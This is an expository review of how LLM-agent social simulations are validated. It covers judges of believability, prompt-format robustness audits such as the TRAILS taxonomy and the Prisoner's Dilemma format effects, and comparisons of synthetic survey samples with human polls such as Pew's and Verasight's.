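The paper reports several errors by the agents. One had heard about Sam's candidacy but failed to retrieve the memory. Another, Tom, remembered that he was going to discuss the election at the party but was not sure there was a party. Isabella invented an announcement by Sam. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, drawing on the LLM's training data about the economist of the same name.

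The agents made some mistakes about places. They entered shops after closing time, walked into an occupied one-person bathroom because dorm bathrooms usually hold several people, and started having lunch at the bar once they learned it existed. They were also too formal and too agreeable, which the researchers attributed to training LLMs to follow instructions. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even one for a professional networking event, and other agents' interests gradually became hers.

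The study is good evidence that memory, reflection and planning make an LLM agent more believable, but it was not designed to test whether real people would act as the agents did. Smallville's residents are invented, so there is no real Klaus whose choice of companion could be compared with the agent's, and no real town in which to check whether 13 of 25 people would hear about the party. Park and others later compared agents with about 1,000 real people. The crowdworkers were people, yet their answers ranked fourth, so believability must differ from closeness to human behaviour. The judges may have been rewarding how well an answer fitted the agent's biography, and an LLM with the memories in its prompt may fit it better than a crowdworker who has just watched a replay.

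Park and colleagues wrote that generative agents should never replace real human input in studies and design. They recommended using the agents for early prototypes and for testing theories that would be difficult or risky to test on people.

### How later studies validated their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025 and classified how 35 studies of interacting LLM agents validated their results. They found five kinds of validation, and some studies had more than one main method:

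| Kind of validation | Example | Main method in |
|---|---|---|
| Human or LLM judgement | Crowdworkers try to tell simulated Reddit threads from real ones | 12 studies |
| Well-known social patterns | People isolate more as an epidemic grows | 14 |
| Earlier models | New agents' purchases are set against those of older agents | At most 2 |
| Human-generated data | Agents given part of a shopper's history predict the rest | 12 |
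| Internal consistency | The outcome is stable when prompts change | 1 |

Larooij and Törnberg classify judgement and loose comparison with known patterns as subjective validation. Of the 35 studies they reviewed, 22 relied mainly on subjective validation and 15 relied on nothing else. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as progress over older agent-based models. But these comparisons often had little to do with the study's claim. If a simulation is meant to show how a platform's algorithm affects its users, matching the style of users' posts is little evidence that it does so. A better test is whether agents share posts and form ties as users do.

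One person did all the coding, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have disagreed. The review describes this as a minor problem because the coding sorted methods and did not interpret ambiguous material. That is reasonable when the question is whether a study used judges at all, but identifying a study's main method takes more judgement. The figure of 15 is therefore probably more reliable than the figure of 22.

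The review covers only the field's first two years, but newer work describes similar habits. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, found that early papers often supported claims about a whole simulated society's behavior with evidence that single agents work well. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) argues that the field is growing too fast for validation standards to spread. A Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year.

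### The trouble with human judges

People are easily swayed by style. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) had participants chat online and decide whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked to a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then picked which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, they judged it to be the human 73% of the time. Evaluators in the Smallville study had also rated the imitation above the human responses.

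Evaluators can also fail to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when both come with a fluent justification. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review by Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026), calls this failure the "Fluency Fallacy". Carol in Dewberry Hollow gave sensible reasons both for staying at home and for going to work, but those reasons don't show what a real person would have done.

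Expert judges know more about the behaviour in question, but they can still reach different verdicts. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) tested a simulated witness for depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses before a trial. Three lawyers compared simulated answers with real testimony without knowing which was which. One had an engineering background and knew the system and LLM-written text well, and this lawyer's results differed from those of the other two. The paper suggests that such reviewers may still notice traces of the LLM. Jones and Bergen's 2023 participants likewise did better if they knew more about LLMs or had played more games.

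Even a perfect judge who reads one transcript at a time would miss under-dispersion, where simulated people vary less than real people do. If 60% of real people with a light cough stay at home but every simulated person with one does, each simulated decision is still believable on its own.

In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had small LLMs predict how particular users had replied to a post, then compared the predictions with the real replies rather than judging plausibility. Further training on Luxembourgish comments cut one model's replies from 2.4 times the real length to 0.9 times, but their average distance in meaning from the real replies rose from 0.58 to 0.61, where 0 is a perfect match. In an English example, someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user replied "Story of my life", while a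 trained model told the poster to be grateful for having a job. Both replies are plausible as social media comments, but they express opposite attitudes.

### LLMs as judges

LLM judges are cheap and can read thousands of transcripts, so researchers increasingly use them in place of people. Larooij and Törnberg object that this is circular, especially when a model rates its own output, and cite evidence that LLMs favour text they wrote themselves. Some LLM judges have also struggled to identify who is speaking, which they must do to judge whether a speaker is in character. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs to identify speakers from context in dialogues from novels, scripts and videos. The best model got about 69% right, compared with 90.8% for people, though newer models may well do better.

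Other results are more favourable. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 Mini, acting as judge, rated 998 real messages from chatbot users and an LLM's reconstructions of them from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and the pacing of information. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. When the researchers altered a model in steps to make it write more like a user, both human raters and the LLM judge gave higher scores at every step, although the judge's scores were consistently lower.

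*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) used o4-mini to count specific behaviours in human and simulated conversations. The model's counts correlated with those of five human annotators at 0.55 for inconsistent behaviour and 0.59 for uncollaborative behaviour, about as well as the annotators' counts correlated with one another. Counting behaviours is a more promising use of an LLM than judging overall realism, because the researcher can compare how often each behaviour occurs in real and simulated conversations and check the counts by hand.

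*MirrorBench* (2026) corrects for a judge's biases with two controls. The judge also compares a human conversation with itself, which shows the highest score it gives to real behaviour, and a simulated conversation with itself. On the resulting scale, 0 means that the simulated user did no better than the simulated control, and 1 means that this judge could not distinguish it from a person, though another judge might.

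Even when LLM and human judges agree, both can be wrong. *GAUGE* (2026) tested AI assistants on tasks set by simulated users, where a program could check whether the assistant had completed the task. It found that an LLM judge can track human satisfaction but still be a poor guide to success, because people were also satisfied with conversations in which the task had failed. Similarly, if human judges mistake fluent decisions for realistic ones, an LLM that agrees with them will make the same mistake.

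### When believability is enough

Larooij and Törnberg accept subjective validation as an initial plausibility check. It is quick and can catch errors a modeller would not have thought to measure, such as Smallville's agents having lunch at the bar. But it should not be the only basis for rejecting a simulation. In Dewberry Hollow, only the yes or no at the end of a reply affects the epidemic, so stilted prose would do no harm if the decisions were right. In the Smallville ranking, a screen that passed only the top three conditions would have rejected the answers written by people.

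Zhao and colleagues think that reproducing a behaviour convincingly can be enough for exploration or illustration. They are concerned about researchers who validate a simulation this way and then use it to test interventions. Testing interventions requires some reason to think that the simulation produces the behaviour in the same way people do. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, although most people don't multiply that way.

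For games, believability is close to the goal itself. Operational validity depends on purpose, and if the purpose is to keep a player engaged, the player's judgement is the relevant human data. Taillandier and colleagues see the greatest practical value of LLM agents in interactive environments and serious games (games made for teaching or discussion), as long as safeguards prevent factual errors. They consider exploratory modelling defensible under certain conditions, but regard precise forecasts from unconstrained LLMs as unsupported.

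Simulations used for training need more careful testing. A lawyer practising on a simulated witness needs one convincing enough to take seriously, and blind comparison with real testimony tests that. But the lawyer also learns which questions work. If the witness gives way too easily, as Isabella did with her party, the exercise could feel entirely realistic and still teach the lawyer to use questions that don't work on real witnesses. To check for this, researchers need to compare how real and simulated witnesses respond to the same line of questioning.

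## Checking how far results depend on the prompt and the model

Before comparing a simulation with people, a modeller has to check that its result doesn't depend heavily on incidental choices, such as how the prompt is formatted. In a cooperation game, agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when the prompt described their personality in a paragraph, but in only 23% when it used bullet points. If people cooperated in 60% of rounds, the agents' rate would be 38 points too high or 37 points too low, depending on the formatting. This check costs less than a human study because it only requires more runs of the simulation.

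### Equivalent changes, changes of substance and chance

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), who ran the game, distinguish changes in representation from changes in design. Changes in representation present the same situation differently, for instance by using bullet points instead of prose, reordering the answer options, or substituting synonyms. Changes in design alter the situation itself, such as which LLM makes the decisions, how much the agents remember, or who meets whom. A conclusion should hold when only the representation changes, but a change in design can legitimately affect it. For example, an epidemic should spread differently if residents meet more people.

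The same prompt can also produce different results from run to run, so a modeller who runs each prompt only once can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the wording or from chance.

Reordering the answer options can be an especially disruptive change to how a question is presented. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested four models on six sets of questions and scored how consistent their answers were. Consistency was 0.91 under paraphrasing but only 0.41 under reordering, and reordering reduced it more on questions about beliefs than on objective ones. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answer by about a fifth of the scale. That study reversed the scale for half of its samples so that the order effects would roughly cancel out.

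Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of the answer options. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in models including Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, found that reversing the options changed the average answer by only 0.03 points. But this is an average across models, so upward shifts in some could have offset downward shifts in others.

### One persona in three formats

The game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each game lasted ten rounds, and Ye and colleagues ran 30 games per condition with each of four models. The persona was a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff, studies the opponent for patterns to exploit, adjusts to gain an advantage and stays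 competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote three versions of it, as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table.

In May 2026 they reported that switching from the paragraph to the list cut cooperation between two agents by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, but by only about 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2. A follow-up in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the change in cooperation for every pair of formats, in percentage points:

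| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Paragraph to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| List to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The list may differ from the paragraph in more than format, since it gives competitiveness its own line. However, the list and the table contain the same four phrases word for word, and the table only adds labels such as "Goal". GPT-5.2 still cooperated 74 points more often with the table. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the list and the table were interchangeable, so a modeller who tested only that model would have missed the problem.

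Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points compared with the standard instructions. Showing the game's history as a narrative instead of a table lowered it by 6 points.

Ye and colleagues also had single agents play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against these strategies, compared with 75 between two LLM agents. Switching from the paragraph to the table changed it by 59 percentage points against the fixed strategies but only 1 between LLM agents. Interaction between agents can therefore hide sensitivity to the prompt as well as amplify it. Against an opponent that always cooperated, agents with the table earned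 2 more payoff points per round than agents with the paragraph. The payoffs allow no larger gap, so agents with the table must have defected in nearly every round and agents with the paragraph in almost none. Yet pairs of agents with the table cooperated in about 97% of rounds.

The two settings differed in their prompts as well as in whether agents interacted. The two-player prompt described the opponent as another model with the same kind of prompt, whereas the single-player prompt mentioned an unknown fixed strategy. Some of the difference in results may come from this wording rather than from interaction.

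### A network of 100 agents

The second test case was a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Over 15 rounds, the agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent, and saw only their neighbours' posts. Ye and colleagues measured whether agents interacted mainly with others who shared their opinion, as in an echo chamber. One measure was assortativity, which is 0 if agents interact regardless of opinion and 1 if they interact only with agents who share their opinion.

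In the May paper, giving agents more like-minded neighbours at the start raised GPT-5.2's assortativity from 0.14 to 0.29. In the October paper, rewriting the agents' bulleted profiles as prose lowered assortativity by 0.19. This change of format had a larger effect than the whole range of starting networks, which one would expect to matter because they differ in substance. With either format, the agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but they often directed it at different people. A modeller who checked only how often agents posted or replied would have found almost no difference.

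The two papers disagree about some of the design changes. In the May paper, showing agents ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened the echo chamber in GPT-5.2, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, of these two changes, only making agents active more often had a significant effect. The October analysis matched runs by random seed and corrected for multiple comparisons, which may explain part of the discrepancy. An audit with 30 runs per condition can still miss small effects or find spurious ones.

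### What to vary, and how much

A robustness audit reruns a simulation under equivalent or equally reasonable set-ups to see whether the conclusion holds. To help researchers choose the set-ups, Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS, a taxonomy with five kinds of representation change and eight kinds of design change. The design changes fall into three levels. Applied to the town with the daily infection notice, it might look like this:

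| Part of TRAILS | Example in the town |
|---|---|
| Representation: format | The resident's biography as prose or a list |
| Representation: order and placement of instructions | The question before or after the newspaper report |
| Representation: wording | "Stay at home" or "remain at home" |
| Representation: presentation of context | Past days as a diary or a table |
| Representation: sequence of interaction | Which of two residents speaks first |
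| Design: agents | The LLM, the personality traits, how beliefs change, how far back memory goes |
| Design: interaction | How many people a resident meets, when the notice appears |
| Design: system | The contact network, the size and make-up of the town |

An accompanying "audit card" sets out the procedure. The researcher states the claim, then decides for each change whether it is relevant, meaning that it has a counterpart in human life or social theory. The researcher also preregisters the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and how much the outcome may change before the claim fails. After the runs, the researcher reports the size and uncertainty of each effect and gives one of four verdicts:

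- Robust: the claim holds under every change tested, with enough coverage and precision.
- Scope-limited: it holds only under some of the relevant conditions.
- Implementation-sensitive: an irrelevant choice, such as formatting, substantially changes the conclusion.
- Inconclusive: the audit had too little coverage or precision to tell.

The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is implementation-sensitive. In their May paper, Ye and colleagues called the echo-chamber claim scope-limited because the share of interactions within the same opinion group passed 50% only in some starting networks. In their October paper, they called it inconclusive because nobody had specified how strong the pattern must be to count as an echo chamber. The later verdict is more defensible because a 50% threshold makes sense for two equal groups, but these agents belonged to three (for, against and neutral).

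How much to test depends on the claim. Ye and colleagues want researchers to show that even an exploratory claim, which only suggests a possibility worth studying, does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. A claim about the mechanism behind a pattern needs checks on the agents, their memory, their interactions, the environment and the measurement. Policy claims need the most testing, because readers may take the simulated effects for predictions. Open-ended simulations and high-stakes subjects also call for more testing.

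Testing everything would be impractical, so Ye and colleagues recommend prioritising the choices most likely to affect the claim and listing those left untested. But their own results show how hard it is to guess which choices matter, since few people would have predicted that a list and a table with the same phrases would differ by 74 points.

### Many defensible set-ups

The same problem affects synthetic samples, whose agents answer survey questions without interacting. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 real people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Combining nine models, various settings for randomness or reasoning effort, three levels of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions gave 252 set-ups, most of them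 defensible. The two questionnaires correlated at 0.26 among the people, while the correlation among the agents ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across set-ups.

Randomness in the LLM's replies does not explain this range, because the set-ups with a temperature of zero spanned all of it. Small changes to a set-up that performed well could also eliminate or reverse its correlation. GPT-3.5, with full demographics and one question at a time, gave a correlation of 0.24 at a temperature of 1, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

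The human correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The agents' correlations typically differed from the human one by only slightly more, 0.26. The study is therefore stronger evidence that results vary between set-ups than that the set-ups are worse than a small human sample.

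Cummins then repeated part of a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which had used GPT-3 to reproduce the relationships between Americans' demographics, attitudes and votes. The original agents' pattern of relationships correlated with the human pattern at 0.72. Of 66 new set-ups, 53 gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84.

No single set-up was best overall, so none could be adopted as a standard. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full demographics did best in the second study, but in the first study it reproduced the correlation less well than about three-quarters of the alternatives. Set-ups that ranked people more accurately on the just-world questionnaire tended to reproduce that correlation slightly less well.

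Cummins suggests choosing a set-up on one part of the human data and testing it on the rest. This failed with the 85 people. The chosen set-up produced a correlation close to the human one in the first half (0.169 against 0.165), but not in the second (−0.02 against 0.357). With the 500 people in the second study, performance dropped only from 0.88 to 0.80. The human sample needs to be fairly large, or the researcher may pick the set-up that best fits the noise.

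Cummins also recommends a specification curve, which plots the results of every reasonable set-up in order of size. Readers can then see whether the reported result is typical or an outlier.

### Auditing the stay-at-home example

Suppose a modeller claims that 50% of the town stays at home when the notice shows 4%, give or take five percentage points. To audit the claim, the modeller writes the prompt in four equivalent ways, the fourth with bullet points, and tries each with three LLMs. With 20 runs per combination, this makes 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 simulations. Here are some made-up results, with each cell showing the average percentage at home over 20 runs:

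| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model C | 59 | 59 | 59 | 35 | 53 |
| Average | 52 | 52 | 52 | 44 | 50 |

The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) splits into four parts:

total = models + wordings + combinations + runs

The models' averages are 3 points below the overall mean, equal to it and 3 points above it, so their part is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. For the wordings it is (4 + 4 + 4 + 36) / 4 = 12. The 12 cells have a variance of 42 around the overall mean, which leaves 42 − 6 − 12 = 24 for combinations, meaning effects that a wording has only with certain models. Finally, suppose that runs within the same cell have a variance of 8. The total is then 50, of which models account for 12%, wordings for 24%, combinations for 48% and chance for 16%.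 (The cell averages still contain a little chance variation, about 8 / 20 = 0.4, which a full analysis would subtract.)

Results range from 35% to 59% across the set-ups, so it would be careless to report only 50% with a margin of error of 0.9 points. That margin treats the 240 runs as independent, and more runs would shrink it without narrowing the range. The modeller should publish the whole table, the exact prompts and model versions, the four parts of the variance and a list of what the audit did not vary. The verdict is implementation-sensitive, since bullet points alone lower Model C's result from 59% to 35%. Models A and B stay within the five-point margin, but dropping Model C after seeing the results would let the modeller choose the answer.

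The 240 runs could also be divided better. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had LLM personas say whether they would buy a product that a customer had mentioned. They split 50 paraphrases of a request for sneakers into two groups and compared the groups as if they described different products. Standard statistical tests should have shown a significant difference about 5% of the time, but with some combinations of numbers of personas, paraphrases and repeats, the tests showed one more than 80% of the time.

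The reason is that one paraphrase can push all personas in the same direction. In Helm and Priebe's model, the probability pᵢⱼ that persona i says yes to wording j follows

logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), pᵢ is the persona's underlying probability of saying yes, uⱼ is the push that wording j gives everybody, and εᵢⱼ is a push specific to one persona and wording. Adding personas averages out εᵢⱼ but not uⱼ, so a thousand personas who read the same sentence still provide only one test of that sentence.

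Helm and Priebe therefore calculate one difference per wording, averaged over all personas. For the town, this could be the difference between simulations with and without the notice. They then randomly flip the signs of these differences many times and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the original average. Four wordings have only 2⁴ = 16 possible sign patterns, so the lowest p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, however strong the effect. It takes at least six wordings to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. In Helm and Priebe's experiments, 20 wordings with five repeats each detected real differences much more often than five wordings with 20 repeats each. The town's modeller could use 16 wordings and three models, with five runs of each combination, which also makes 240 runs.

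Results also depend on the model version. Helm and Priebe compared personas' interest in sneakers and boots across ten models from two families, and both the size and the direction of the preference varied even within a family. Several models gave almost all yes or almost all no answers, so they showed little preference between the two. The modeller therefore has to repeat any audit when a provider replaces the version that the simulation used.

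### Stable but wrong

A simulation can pass an audit and still be inaccurate. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues showed this with a survey about plant-based meat, summarised by their research centre in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They repeated the survey in three weekly waves, producing 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini alongside three human samples, for a total of 11,648 observations of 123 variables. The synthetic samples passed 59% of the checks for consistency between waves when a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, and 75% when the models generated respondents one after another. Creating a diverse set of personas first and then expanding it into a larger sample raised the pass rate to 86%, practically the same as the 87% for people.

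The more elaborate methods mainly made the samples more reproducible. Agreement with the human answers improved much less, and the average score stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions.

### People respond to wording too

People are sensitive to wording too, so the same sensitivity in a model is not always a defect. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, an effect that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) puts at around 10%, citing earlier research. They also answer differently when a question asks about "forbidding" something rather than "not allowing" it. An agent that ignored such differences would be unrealistic. Cummins cites a study in which people changed their moral judgements when a slight rewording changed the meaning of a scenario, while LLMs gave almost the same ratings.

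This defence applies only to text that people would also read, such as the notice or the question. It doesn't cover the 75-point drop in cooperation, because human players aren't given a bulleted list describing their own personality. Ye and colleagues therefore class persona format as irrelevant to claims about cooperation, but the framing of the game as relevant.

If people also read the text, a change to it should shift agents' decisions by as much as it shifts people's. To test this, the modeller randomly gives one version to half of the people and half of the agents, and the other version to the rest. The modeller then calculates the effect error by comparing the two versions, instead of comparing the presence and absence of the notice. If a new wording of the notice keeps an extra 4% of people at home but an extra 20% of agents, the error is 16 percentage points. The test should also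 include changes that don't affect people's decisions, such as small typos, to check that they don't affect agents' decisions either.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, ran a version of this test on nine models with 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to affect people's answers, such as the order of the options or whether "don't know" was one of them. Others differed only in typos or scrambled letters. No model shifted in the human direction on all five biases tested, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to typos or scrambling. Models trained on human feedback to be better assistants were generally less responsive than their base versions to the changes that affect people, and more responsive to typos. How closely a model matched human opinions did not indicate whether it responded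 to wording as people do.

The study has two important limits. It compared only the direction of the models' shifts with trends from earlier research. It did not compare the size of those shifts with new human answers to the same questions. The models it tested, which include Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are also old.

More recent work on yes-or-no questions has not found a consistent human-like pattern either. Braun tested 37,975 question variations and, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), found that LLMs leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people tend towards "yes". In the benchmark's own tests, some models were strongly inclined to say yes and others to say no. Both studies used classification or logic tasks rather than opinion questions, so the size of the bias may not carry over to surveys.

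The bias could matter a great deal in Dewberry Hollow, where answering "yes" keeps a resident at home. A model that leans towards "no" would send more residents out and make the simulated epidemic worse. To measure the bias, a modeller could ask half of the agents whether to stay at home and the other half whether to go out, then do the same with people.

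## Comparing agents' survey answers with a population's

Opinion surveys are the largest source of human answers for testing LLM agents. A researcher can ask a synthetic sample the same questions that a polling organisation asked thousands of people, then compare the answers. Most arguments about whether LLMs can stand in for people began with this comparison, and companies now use it to justify selling synthetic surveys.

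### From a human survey to a synthetic one

The researcher first needs a persona for each agent. The simplest source is the survey itself, since each agent can take on one respondent's age, sex, education, party and other traits. Without individual records, the researcher can draw traits at random from the known make-up of a group, a method called random silicon sampling. According to the online research notes *AI-generated survey data*, about 200 such agents were enough for stable estimates of Americans' votes in 2020.

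Each agent then answers the survey's questions with the original wording and options, and the researcher weights the answers as a pollster would. If wᵢ is the weight of agent i, the estimated share choosing option k is

share(k) = (sum of wᵢ over agents who chose k) / (sum of wᵢ over all agents)

Suppose 60 of 100 agents are graduates, but only 35% of the town's adults are. Each graduate gets a weight of 35/60, or 0.58, and each non-graduate gets 65/40, or 1.63. If 70% of the graduates and 40% of the non-graduates say they would stay at home, the raw share is 58% and the weighted share is 50.5%. With several traits, pollsters use raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait at a time, repeating until the weighted sample matches the census on all of them.

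Weighting corrects the make-up of the sample, but if simulated graduates answer differently from real ones, neither weighting nor adding more agents will correct the difference.

The last step is to compare the answers, first overall and then by subgroup, because subgroup errors can cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 10% of one and 90% of the other support a policy. If the agents' figures are 25% and 75%, their overall figure of 50% is right, but they are off by 15 points for each party. Some error is unavoidable even when surveying people. If the true share is 50%, a random sample of 1,000 is off by about 1.3 points on average, and a subgroup of 100 is off by about 4.

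### Algorithmic fidelity and the early counter-evidence

Argyle and colleagues carried out this procedure with GPT-3 in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model reproduces the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in different human groups, and set four criteria for it:

- Social science Turing test: people can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
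- Backward continuity: a reader can infer the persona's traits from the answers.
- Forward continuity: the answers follow naturally from the persona in content, tone and form.
- Pattern correspondence: demographics, attitudes and behaviour relate to one another as they do in human data.

A judge can check the first three by reading, so they have the same weaknesses as other tests of believability. Only pattern correspondence requires statistics about people.

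Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and had it predict each person's vote for president. Across three elections, the predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94, on a measure designed for two-way choices. The strength of the links between variables (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) differed from that in the human data by only 0.026 on average. GPT-3's training data ended before the 2020 election, so it can't have memorised that year's result. The predictions were much worse, though, for people who leaned towards neither party. Vote choice is an easy test, since knowing that someone is a strong Republican is nearly enough to predict their vote.

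Later in 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with Americans' answers in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* The gap between the models' opinions and the general public's was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group reduced the gap only modestly. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people, and one gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

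Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, also took personas from the ANES but asked how warmly each person felt towards various social and political groups. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo's average ratings were close to the human averages, but its individual ratings varied too little. Nearly half of the regression coefficients, which estimate how feelings change with one trait while the others stay fixed, differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of those had the wrong sign. These errors matter more to social scientists than an error in the average, because they mostly use surveys to study such relationships. The result also conflicts with the good pattern correspondence in the GPT-3 study, but the two studies used different models and outcomes, and Cummins later showed how much such results can change with the set-up alone.

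### Pew's test of digital twins

All of these models are now old. On 30 September 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI-generated answers could duplicate the results of Pew's high-quality polls. The researchers used digital twins, the most detailed kind of persona. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The agents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

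The errors for particular groups weaken one of the main arguments for synthetic samples, which is that they would save pollsters the most money on people who are scarce or hard to reach. A client who buys a synthetic survey of such a group usually has no data from real respondents that would expose a mistake.

Pew's test also covered topical questions and factual knowledge. Topical questions are difficult because an LLM has no information about events after its training unless the prompt describes them. On factual questions, an LLM can give many correct answers that most people can't, so to match a population, agents have to give the same wrong answers as people do, at the same rates.

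### A poll built from census records

A test by the survey company Verasight shows question by question where such agents fail. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from American census microdata and added facts about each person's local area, such as median income and the 2020 vote. The census doesn't record political views, so they trained regression models on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their finances and source of news. They then gave each profile to GPT-5.4, which assigned a probability to every possible answer to 16 questions. Finally, they weighted the results by raking.

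The estimates missed the human share for each answer option by 6.6 percentage points on average. The error depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Options | Average error per option | Answers that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Approval of President Trump | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
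| Federal budget trade-off | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Awareness of the US strike on Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The last column is the total variation distance, which equals half the number of options times the average error per option. The error per option can mislead when questions have different numbers of options. The agents were equally far from the public on tariffs and on statehood by this measure, although the error per option was much larger for statehood. In an earlier Verasight study, GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions, most of them about non-political topics such as health care and education, with an average error of 14.5 points across 305 options. By the same conversion, about 43% of the answers to a typical question would have had to change to match the public's.

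The agents did best on questions where party loyalty nearly determines the answer. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variance in presidential approval and in voting intentions for Congress. Pollsters have also published thousands of results on both questions, so the LLM may have learned the overall results as well as how partisans think. The January 2026 strike on Venezuela happened after the LLM was trained. The question described the strike, but the model still had to estimate how many people had heard about it.

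Two features of the set-up probably make the agents look more accurate than they are. The prompt recommended how often to answer "don't know", from 2–5% on familiar questions to 18–35% on obscure policies, and a modeller would need a source for those figures. The human benchmark also came from the same pool of interviews that supplied the agents' political attitudes, although the LLM was never given the answers it had to predict. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

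### Are groups too far apart or too close together?

Errors were larger within parties than overall, at 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Morris and colleagues report that the LLM's answers for every party were too close to an even split, which made Republicans too left-wing and Democrats too right-wing. This seems to be the opposite of Pew's result, in which differences between demographic groups were exaggerated.

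The way Verasight built its personas may explain part of this. Separate regressions predicted each agent's party, ideology and vote from demographic and local data. If the program also drew the three values separately, it would have created too many Democrats with conservative views or a vote for Trump. The parties would then look too similar even with a perfect LLM. Morris and colleagues put the error from these predictions at 3.6 points and assign the remaining 3.0 to the LLM, but the 3.6 points are for different questions, so subtracting them from the total doesn't isolate the LLM's error. Giving the LLM the real combinations of traits from the interviews would show how much of the error comes from the personas.

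*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading LLMs with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. They were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

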